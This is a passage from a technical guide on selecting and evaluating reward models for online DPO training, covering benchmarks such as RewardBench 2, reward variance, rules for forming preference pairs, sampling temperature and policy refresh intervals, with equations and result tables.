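|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One score per response | 8 readings |
| Multi-objective | Several ratings, combined into one score | 8 readings |
| Pairwise | Probability that one response beats another | 10 to 28 comparisons |
| Generative | Written rating or verdict | 8 ratings or 10 to 28 comparisons, each with text to write |

Comparing all eight responses in pairs takes 28 comparisons. Ten are enough to find the best and the worst if the verdicts contain no cycles. Four comparisons split the responses into winners and losers, three more find the best winner, and another three find the worst loser. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

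A scalar model scores responses quickly because it processes all the words of a response in parallel. A 70-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes to score the roughly 7,500 responses in Malik and colleagues' benchmark. At the same rates, scoring the 160,000 responses in one pass of Peng and colleagues' run would take about three hours with an 8-billion-parameter model and eleven with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model also needs about 140 gigabytes of GPU memory for its weights alone, compared with 16 for the smaller one.

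A generative reward model writes its verdicts one token at a time, so comparing every pair of responses can take more tokens than generating the responses. Eight responses per prompt make 28 pairs. If each response and each verdict is 500 tokens long, the responses take 4,000 tokens and the comparisons take 14,000. With two responses per prompt, the responses take 1,000 tokens and the single comparison takes 500.

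### Using DPO's implicit reward instead

A developer who has already trained a policy with offline DPO could avoid a separate reward model by scoring responses with that policy's implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The labels must come from a frozen copy of the policy. If the current policy labelled its own pairs, the chosen response would always be the one its implicit reward already scored higher, so training could never correct a wrong ranking.

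Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO policies trained on the same preference data. They started from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often each kind of reward ranked new pairs correctly. On pairs from the same source as the training data, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other sources, it was more accurate in 95%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

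One of their tests closely resembles online training. They kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but replaced the responses with new ones from Llama 3 models, including one trained with iterative DPO. The explicit model was again more accurate.

A modest difference in accuracy visibly affected the trained policy. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, starting from an offline DPO policy with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. The rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. The result comes from one small policy, but it is consistent with Dong and colleagues' conjecture that judging generalises better than writing. The implicit reward still improved the policy, so it remains an option when there isn't enough memory or time for a separate model.

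### What RewardBench 2 measures

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts across six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good response higher than three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

- Factuality: the bad responses contain errors, often subtle ones.
- Precise instruction following: the bad responses break a rule that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u".
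- Maths: the bad responses reach a wrong answer.
- Safety: the reward model must recognise when a response should refuse and when it should help.
- Focus: the bad responses drift away from the question.
- Ties: a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has many good answers. The reward model should put all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any.

Domain scores are more useful than the average for choosing a reward model. The second-ranked model in Malik and colleagues' comparison averaged 82.1% but scored only 54.4% on precise instructions, so it would be a doubtful choice for training that skill.

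A reward model does better on Ties if it keeps the gaps between its scores for good answers small, but online DPO normally uses only the order of the scores to form pairs. If all the sampled responses are correct and "red" scores 0.01 more than "green", the policy is trained to prefer "red" as strongly as if the gap were large. Over many updates, this could make the policy's answers less varied even though the reward model did well on Ties.

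A second general benchmark adds little to the first. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 with the original RewardBench and 0.96 with RM-Bench. Three of the models were poor, by design or by accident, which probably inflates these correlations, but a developer who has run one general benchmark still gains more from a narrower test. RM-Bench's hard pairs, introduced above, test whether length and formatting can mislead a reward model. ReWordBench tests whether typos and paraphrases change the model's ranking of responses.

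### Good at selecting, less reliable for training

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts two uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks the one to show, without any training. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and 113 reward models each picked one response per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

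The second use was PPO training, starting from the same Tulu model. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1% on nine tests, and its developers' own offline DPO version averaged 60.3%. PPO with each of the 17 reward models gave the following results.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, prompts similar to the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
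| Tulu-based, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score reliably predicted a poor policy. Above about 50%, higher scores stopped helping. Within the first group, a 19-point gap in scores made almost no difference to the policy. Without the three poor models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7, because the Llama-based models had the highest scores and the worst results.

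Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both start from the Llama 3.1 base model, but different teams trained them further in different ways. A reward model built on one gave poor results with a policy from the other, even though the two shared a base model and tokenizer. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap. They recommend training one's own base model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the finished version. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took them 64 GPU hours per pass through the data, about a twelfth of the compute for one PPO run.

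Their 120 training runs also give some guidance on how to train a reward model. Combining the Tulu and Skywork preference data gave better average scores than either set alone for every base model on which they tried all three. Starting from an instruction-tuned model also helped, with 72.8% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against 64.9% for the Llama base model. A second pass through the data improved the score in some cases, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

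Whether the lineage effect applies to online DPO is uncertain. The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at best-of-N selection, using responses from the same Tulu model that PPO later failed to train well with them. Online DPO begins with much the same selection, so at least its first pairs should have been good. PPO also uses a value network, which online DPO lacks and which developers often initialise from the reward model. A mismatch there could harm PPO alone, though Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation. In Peng and colleagues' DPO runs, WildReward improved a Llama policy despite coming from the unrelated Qwen family. Shared lineage is a sensible tie-breaker for online DPO, but the evidence doesn't justify rejecting a strong reward model for lack of it.

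### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy is not enough to judge a reward model for policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but these methods also use the gaps between them. A reward model can rank every response correctly while giving them all nearly the same score.

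They measure the gaps by the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The policy gradient, leaving aside the KL penalty, explains why this matters:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

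where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. If all the likely responses score close to the average, every term is close to zero and the policy barely moves. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient can't grow quickly enough to escape this. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum time. The result holds for any measure of quality, including the true one.

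A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. The best reward model for one policy may also be a poor choice for another, because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to generate.

#### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of every response. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, after supervised fine-tuning. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses ("on-policy") and UltraFeedback responses written by other models ("off-policy"), all labelled by ArmoRM. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together but their order unchanged. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing the variances.

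| Reward model | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on 50% on-policy pairs | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on 0% on-policy pairs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM (the "truth") | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The team then trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that, like GRPO, compares several responses to one prompt. Training with the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself did. After one pass, the true gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of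 variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

The negative correlations are weak evidence about ordinary reward models because they come from so few models, one of which was built to make accuracy look uninformative. The advantage of high variance was also temporary. In longer runs with the trained reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

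#### Does the argument apply to DPO?

In online DPO, by contrast, the squeezed and original versions of ArmoRM would produce identical runs. Squeezing changes no ranking, so pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest would form the same pairs. Razin and colleagues leave methods like DPO to future work, but they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, which also depends only on the ranking.

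The slowdown returns if the program draws labels at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Suppose response $a$ scores $\Delta$ more than response $b$, so that $a$ becomes the chosen response with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, the average gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x)\big].$$

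For a gap of 0.1, $p - \tfrac12$ is about 0.025. Always choosing the higher-scoring response raises it to 0.5, which makes the signal 20 times as strong. A rule that discards pairs with small gaps would also make the spread of scores matter again, because a model with squeezed scores would lose most of its pairs. Rounding can have a similar effect. The 16-bit format that many training programs use (bfloat16) stores numbers between 8 and 16 in steps of 0.0625, so scores of 10.01 and 10.02 become equal.

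Small gaps between reward scores usually mean that the reward model's ranking is uncertain, as they did for WildReward. A policy-gradient method gives uncertain pairs little weight, whereas DPO gives them as much as any other pair. A low spread of reward scores is therefore likely to cause wrong labels in online DPO, but would slow progress in PPO.

That makes on-policy accuracy more important for DPO than the Pythia correlations suggest. If a fraction $q$ of labels is wrong at random, the average gradient at the start shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2q$. The on-policy accuracies of 66.0% and 58.7% in the table would leave 32% and 17% of the full gradient. Those accuracies are for ordinary pairs, and labels should be more accurate when each pair is the best and worst of eight responses, but systematic errors would do more damage than random ones. Public benchmark scores can also be misleading,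 since among the five trained reward models in the table, the one most accurate on other models' responses was the least accurate on the policy's own. Making half of the training pairs on-policy recovered most of the lost accuracy, with almost no loss elsewhere.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies confirm that a reward model's ordinary accuracy only weakly predicts how good the trained policy will be, though they too used reinforcement learning instead of online DPO. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM to simulate the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

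Their explanation is that some errors do no harm. A response that scores below the policy's average on a prompt generally loses probability during training, so it matters little if the reward model wrongly ranks it above a better one. They therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which counts a comparison between a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ as passed if

$$r(x, y^-) < \max\{r(x, y^+),\, \bar r(x)\},$$

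with $\bar r(x)$ estimated from the policy's own samples. This usually predicted the result better than ordinary accuracy, but still not well. The idea partly fits online DPO, because the highest-scoring of eight responses can never be below their average. However, a good response with the lowest score would become the rejected one, and harm-aware accuracy can overlook that error.

Some reward model errors even help training, according to Shang and colleagues. If a mediocre response is much more common than an excellent one, policy-gradient training can settle on the mediocre one for a long time. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low reward avoids this delay. Online DPO may have the same problem. If the excellent response has a probability of 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, so the mediocre response could be chosen in the other 92%.

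Lai and colleagues found an even sharper mismatch among generative reward models. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%), but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The models differed in how often they reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, such as praising a bulleted list when the real difference was empathy. This happened in 37% of RRM-32B's correct RewardBench 2 verdicts and 20% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the reward models in the study, the trained policy's results had a correlation of 0.38 with accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 0.92 with accuracy that also required a sound reason.

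The second figure needs confirmation because it rests on a small number of reward models, some of which the team had trained to give sound reasons, and because another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which reasons were sound. Still, reading a few dozen written verdicts takes little time, and a scalar model doesn't allow this check because it outputs only a score.

Specialised benchmarks have not solved the problem either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, the highest of the three personalised benchmarks it compared. For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports correlations with best-of-N results of 0.70 for its own benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2, a difference too small to matter with so few models. The benchmark closest to this method is Preference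 Proxy Evaluations (PPE), whose measures were checked against DPO-trained policies, but Lai and colleagues point out that the DPO was offline.

### A check before training

Public scores are good enough to draw up a shortlist. A developer can drop any reward model that scores badly on RM-Bench's hard pairs or in the domains the policy will be trained on, and any that is too slow or too large to run beside the policy. The developer can then run a small test of two or three candidates on the policy's own responses.

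1. Set aside about 300 training prompts, with the same mix of tasks as the full set. Have the starting policy write eight responses to each, using the temperature and length limit planned for training.
2. Score all 2,400 responses with every candidate. At Malik and colleagues' rate, this takes an 8-billion-parameter scalar model less than three minutes.
3. Pick one random pair per prompt, the same for every candidate, and find out which response is better without using any of the candidates. A verifier can do this for maths. For other tasks, use people or a strong judge that sees each pair in both orders. Replace pairs with no clear winner, such as two correct solutions.
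4. Calculate each candidate's accuracy on these pairs.
5. Form the pairs that each candidate would produce in training, normally its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and label those as well. The share it gets wrong is the best available estimate of the error rate at the start of the run.
6. Count how often each candidate's chosen response is the longer one, and compare this with the independent labels. Then add headings, bullet points or padding to about 50 responses without changing their content, and see whether the scores rise.
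7. For each prompt, record the standard deviation of the eight scores and the gap between the highest and the lowest. Count exact ties, and check whether accuracy falls when the gap is small. If it does, a minimum gap may be worth using in training.

With 300 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about five points. If two candidates disagree on 60 of the pairs, one has to be right on about 38 of them before the difference is convincing. The test can therefore expose a bad reward model, but it can't show which of two good ones is better. In that case it is reasonable to choose the one that needs less compute or is more closely related to the policy. None of the studies above tried this procedure with online DPO, so there is no established pass mark.

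A reward model that is accurate on the starting policy's responses may become less accurate as training changes what the policy writes. Keeping the 300 prompts out of training allows the test to be repeated on a later checkpoint, with new responses and labels.

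## Sampling responses and forming preference pairs

After a developer chooses a reward model, the training program uses its scores to form preference pairs. The pairs depend on how many responses the policy generates for each prompt, the sampling temperature, and the rules for choosing which responses to pair and which prompts to skip.

### How many responses

Sampling more responses per prompt raises the quality of the best one, with diminishing returns. If the scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution, the highest score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two responses, 1.03 with four, 1.42 with eight, 1.77 with sixteen and 2.75 with two hundred.

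Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, measured how the number of responses sampled per prompt affects the trained policy. They sampled responses from four Llama and Mistral models, scored them with ArmoRM, and ran one round of DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Training with two responses per prompt raised it to 31.9%, and with five to 45.2%. Twenty responses gave 46.9%, a gain too small to distinguish from noise, and the rate then fell to 43.0% with 60 responses and 42.0% with 400. Their later experiments showed that the fall has more to do with the choice of rejected response than with the number sampled.

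The number of responses sampled can also vary by prompt. *BEACON* (2025) starts with three and uses a Bayesian stopping rule to decide whether to sample more, up to a limit of 16.

### Temperature

The policy gives each possible next token a raw score $z_i$, and the program samples that token with a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$, the responses come from the policy's own distribution. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T = 1$, the likelier one rises to 85% at $T = 0.8$ and to 94% at $T = 0.5$. Over hundreds of tokens, a low temperature produces responses that are nearly identical. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common, which can make a response incoherent, and the policy learns little from rejecting incoherent text.

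Lanchantin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and Xiao and colleagues at 0.8. A temperature of 1.0 suits the online loss, which is an average over the policy's own responses, while 0.8 produces fewer broken responses. Both values are conventions more than findings. A developer can choose a temperature by running a trial, counting duplicates and reading some of the lowest-scoring responses. If most of those are incoherent, the temperature is too high.

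### One group of eight, paired five ways

Suppose that the policy writes eight responses to one prompt, with these invented scores:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

| Rule | Pairs formed | Average score gap | Depends on score size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | A over H | 5.5 | No |
| Highest against random | A over one of the other seven | 2.2 | No |
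| Random pair | One of the 28 possible pairs | 1.9 | No |
| All pairs | All 28 | 1.9 | No |
| All pairs with a gap of at least 1 | 17 | 2.7 | Yes |

Training on all pairs uses every response but still ignores the size of the scores. Every pair has a weight of one half at the start of training, so the average gradient over the 28 pairs is

$$-\frac{\beta}{56}\sum_{i} c_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

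where $c_i$ is the number of responses that $y_i$ beats minus the number that beat it. From A to H, the values are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. GRPO would instead use each score minus the average of 6.0. The two methods even disagree about the direction for E, which scores above the average but loses to four of the other seven responses. GRPO raises its probability slightly, whereas all-pairs DPO lowers it.

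### What pairing discards

Replacing every score $r$ with $g(r)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, leaves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses the same, because $r(x,y_a) > r(x,y_b)$ holds exactly when $g(r(x,y_a)) > g(r(x,y_b))$. The gradient also stays the same, because the DPO loss contains log-probabilities but no reward-model scores. Taking the exponential of the scores above would turn 7.9 into about 2,697 and 2.4 into about 11, but the program would still form the pair A over H. The function $g$ could differ from prompt to prompt, so calibration across prompts matters only if the program uses scores or margins to filter or weight the pairs.

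The pair also doesn't show how good the chosen response is. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) adds that a single pair ignores other good responses to the prompt, and that updates based on one sampled pair can vary widely.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, tested a loss that keeps the size of the gap. If $m$ is the DPO margin, $\Delta r$ the gap between the two scores and $\eta$ a scaling factor, one version of the loss is, up to a constant,

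$$-\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad p = \sigma(\eta\, \Delta r).$$

The loss is smallest at $m = \eta\,\Delta r$, so a larger score gap means a larger optimal margin. With $\eta = 1$, $p$ is 0.996 for A over H and 0.525 for B over C, whereas ordinary DPO sets $p$ to 1 for both pairs.

The Nvidia team used one large reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the trained policies, so the labels were correct by construction. In offline training with 8-billion-parameter policies, DPO won 71.6% of comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts and the new loss won 72.8%, a difference within the margin of error. At 70 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead, at 82.2% to 80.9%. Discarding score size therefore did little harm even when the scores were exactly right. The comparison did not include online DPO.

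### Picking the top score also picks errors

A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose that each score is $s = q + e$, where the true quality $q$ has a standard deviation of 1 across the responses to a prompt and the error $e$ has a standard deviation of $\tau$. Assume that both are normally distributed, independent and centred on zero. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$, and the best estimate of a response's quality is $s/(1+\tau^2)$. With eight responses, the expected score of the winner splits into

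$$\underbrace{\frac{1.42}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}}_{\text{true quality}} + \underbrace{\frac{1.42\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}}_{\text{error}}.$$

For $\tau = 1$, the winner's expected score is about 2.0, half of which is error. For $\tau = 0.5$, the expected score is made up of about 1.27 of true quality and about 0.32 of error. A perfect reward model would pick a winner with an expected quality of 1.42.

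The lowest score is too low for the same reason. At $\tau = 1$, the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses is about 4.0 in score but only 2.0 in quality. The quality gap is still large enough to make this pair the least likely to be mislabelled. Under the same assumptions, the program labels about 4% of these pairs the wrong way round, compared with 17% if it pairs the highest-scoring response with a random one and 25% if it picks both at random.

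Unlike systematic errors, independent errors point in different directions on different prompts, so they partly cancel over a training run. If the whole error at $\tau = 1$ were a bonus for length, the chosen response would on average be one standard deviation longer than the group's mean, and the rejected response one standard deviation shorter. Every batch would then push the policy towards longer answers.

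Assuming a normal distribution also makes large samples look safer than they are. Under that assumption, the winner's true quality keeps rising with the number of responses, reaching about 1.9 for 200 responses at $\tau = 1$. If the reward model occasionally makes very large errors, true quality does not keep rising this way, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that triggers such an error.

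### What the experiments favour

To find out why large samples hurt performance, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each of their four models on all 21 possible pairings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave a length-controlled win rate of 43.1%. Replacing the lowest-scoring response with the one two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate to 48.1%. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response one standard deviation above it gave 34.6%.

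In a repeat with 400 responses, rejecting the response nearest two standard deviations below the mean gave 49.1%, while rejecting one of average quality gave 48.2%, so two standard deviations is not a precise optimum. It is safer to conclude that the rejected response should be clearly worse than the chosen one, but not the worst of hundreds.

They attribute the poor result for the extreme pair to a very large score gap saturating the DPO loss. This confuses the reward model's scores with the policy's implicit rewards, which are what the loss uses and which start at zero for every response. A more likely cause is that the worst of hundreds of responses is often obviously broken, so the policy can separate the pair without learning what makes an answer good. The training loss was lowest on these pairs, which is consistent with this explanation.

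With eight responses the problem is much smaller. The lowest-scoring response lies on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean, and it is more than two standard deviations below on only about 17% of prompts. A developer who samples dozens of responses can pick the chosen response from the whole sample and use the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the rejected response, as Xiao and colleagues propose.

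The rejected response also seems to matter less than the chosen one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a Skywork reward model to rank five responses of different quality for each prompt. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen one from low quality to the best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, changing the rejected one from high quality to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. They also cite an earlier study in which rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst.

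The evidence on using more than one pair is mixed. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) report that losses over whole groups of responses consistently beat a single pair, both offline with reward-model scores and online with a program that checked maths answers. However, they usually chose the single pair at random, and they describe pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one as a stronger baseline. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial change on maths when they paired every correct response with every incorrect one. Sun and colleagues found no significant gain from training on four responses instead of two.

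*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compares ways of choosing pairs more directly, but for image generation. Training on the pairs with the largest score gap gave the best results, followed by training on all six pairs from four images, and then on the pairs with the smallest gap. These results may not carry over to text, but the order is consistent with the calculation of label errors above.

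Training on all eight responses also takes about four times the compute of training on two, and a simple implementation has to keep the intermediate results for all eight in memory. Leng and colleagues avoid holding them all at once by first calculating each response's weight in the gradient, then processing the responses separately with those weights fixed, which gives the same gradient.

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest is therefore a reasonable default for groups of about eight, and Lanchantin and colleagues chose it for chat prompts because it is simple and stable. However, most of the evidence comes from offline runs, and other aims, such as more varied writing or the active selection tested in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), may need a different rule.

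### Margin thresholds and weights

A minimum gap removes pairs that the reward model is likely to rank wrongly, as the figures for WildReward suggested, but it makes the scale of the scores matter again. A fixed minimum requires a gap of 1 to mean the same thing on every prompt, but only a threshold on the chosen response's score requires the scores themselves to be comparable. *AIR* (2025) found that pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 produced policies that were 9.35 points better overall than those from pairs with similar gaps whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Bradley-Terry scores need not be comparable between prompts, so setting a minimum score for the chosen response could remove certain kinds of prompt.

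*Ada-RS* (2026) uses a gradual filter that keeps a pair with probability $e^{(\Delta - \Delta_{\max})/\beta_{\text{rs}}}$, where $\Delta$ is the pair's gap, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap on that prompt, and $\beta_{\text{rs}}$ sets how strict the filter is. With $\beta_{\text{rs}} = 1$, the filter always keeps A over H, keeps B over H 45% of the time and almost never keeps B over C.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) instead gives more weight to pairs with small gaps, on the grounds that they are the most informative. It reports better results than its baselines on a summarisation task. Which approach is right depends on whether small gaps reflect subtle differences in quality or errors by the reward model. A developer can find out by measuring the reward model's accuracy on such pairs.

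### Near-equal responses, ties and duplicates

When using a verifier, Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped any prompt whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. This removed roughly half of the maths prompts in each batch, so they included twice as many maths prompts as chat prompts when they trained on both.

A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so the program forms a pair even when all eight responses are equally good. If the labels are random, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution. Pan and colleagues prove that if the two are also drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the reference model. Each update still changes the weights, so these prompts add noise. A slight bias in the reward model towards headings or length does more harm, because it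 determines every label on these prompts.

A margin threshold only partly solves this. With $\tau = 1$, eight responses of identical quality still have an expected gap of 2.8 between the highest and lowest scores, compared with 4.0 when quality varies. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation on each prompt would make things worse, because the expected gap would be about the same on both kinds of prompt. A better test is to score the top and bottom responses with a second reward model and skip the prompt if the two models rank them differently.

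If a generative reward model gives all eight responses the same rating, the program should skip the prompt. If several responses share the top rating, it should pick one at random. Taking the first can favour short responses if the program receives responses in the order they finish, since short ones tend to finish first. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes two variants of the loss, DPO-RK and DPO-R, that model ties explicitly.

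Duplicates reduce the effective size of the sample. If eight responses contain only three distinct texts, the expected top score falls from 1.42 to 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. *Q-Reflector* (2026), a study of models that review actions in graphical interfaces, removed duplicates and truncated responses before pairing. Its 880 inputs yielded 559 pairs, with at most two per input, so at least 321 inputs yielded none.

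A pair of identical texts has a gradient of zero and wastes a place in the batch. If two responses share an opening, the terms for the shared tokens cancel, and only the text after the first difference affects the update. Near-duplicates are therefore risky when the reward model's preference is arbitrary, but valuable when the difference is a real mistake, such as one wrong digit in a calculation. A program can safely delete exact copies before scoring, but it should keep near-copies whenever a verifier or a second reward model confirms which one is better.

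## Refreshing the policy and keeping training stable

A developer also has to decide how often to refresh the copy of the policy that generates the responses. Frequent refreshes keep the pairs close to what the policy currently generates, but training has to wait for new responses each time. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this trade-off by varying the refresh interval $s$, from every training step ($s = 1$) to never ($s = \infty$).

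### How Meta compared refresh intervals

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy Peng and colleagues also used. For chat, the prompts were only 1,000 opening messages from WildChat. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the team paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. A full run made 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so it went through the whole set 48 times. Responses grew longer during training, so the team kept the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted Athene score on about 470 held-out prompts.

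The maths prompts came from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems with known answers. The team removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left about 261,000 problems. Instead of a reward model, the team used a verifier that compared each final answer with the known one. The maths runs are therefore evidence about refreshing the policy, but they do not test a learned reward model.

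### Results for chat

GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o judged the chat policies. GPT-4-1106 is the 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo that also generated the answers the policies were compared against in AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o is a later OpenAI model. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
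|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, depending on the benchmark and judge. The evaluation error is much smaller, below 2 points (one standard error) on AlpacaEval and at most about 3 points (95% interval) on Arena-Hard.

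The size of the gains depends heavily on the judge. Offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 26 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but by only 7 with GPT-4o. An 83% win rate from an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore better read as a sign that the training worked than as a measure of the model's quality.

Semi-online training scored within five points of online training on three of the four measures, and the longer interval, $s = 10$, did slightly better than $s = 5$ on both AlpacaEval columns. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, however, $s = 10$ scored 43.0 against 50.4 for online DPO, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online DPO perform similarly, which fits most of the table, but the Arena-Hard result is a reason to try $s = 5$ before $s = 10$.

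They also tried $s = 100$ for chat but found it too unstable with their settings. With 1,000 prompts and 32 per update, an interval of 100 updates covers the whole set about three times before the policy that generates the responses changes.

### Results for maths

With the verifier, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 47.4% for the untrained policy to 53.7% with offline DPO and 58.7% with online DPO. Semi-online DPO reached 58.9% at $s = 100$ and 57.2% at $s = 10$, and GRPO reached 58.1%. The reported errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the only clear difference among the training methods is that online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO all beat offline DPO. The errors come from sampling 50 answers to each problem and don't cover variation between training runs, which the study does not report.

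An interval of 100 updates was therefore harmless in maths but unusable in chat. The maths runs had many more prompts, so 100 updates of 64 problems used only a small part of the set. They also had a $\beta$ ten times as large, exact labels, and a reference model that was updated along with the policy. Any of these could explain the difference.

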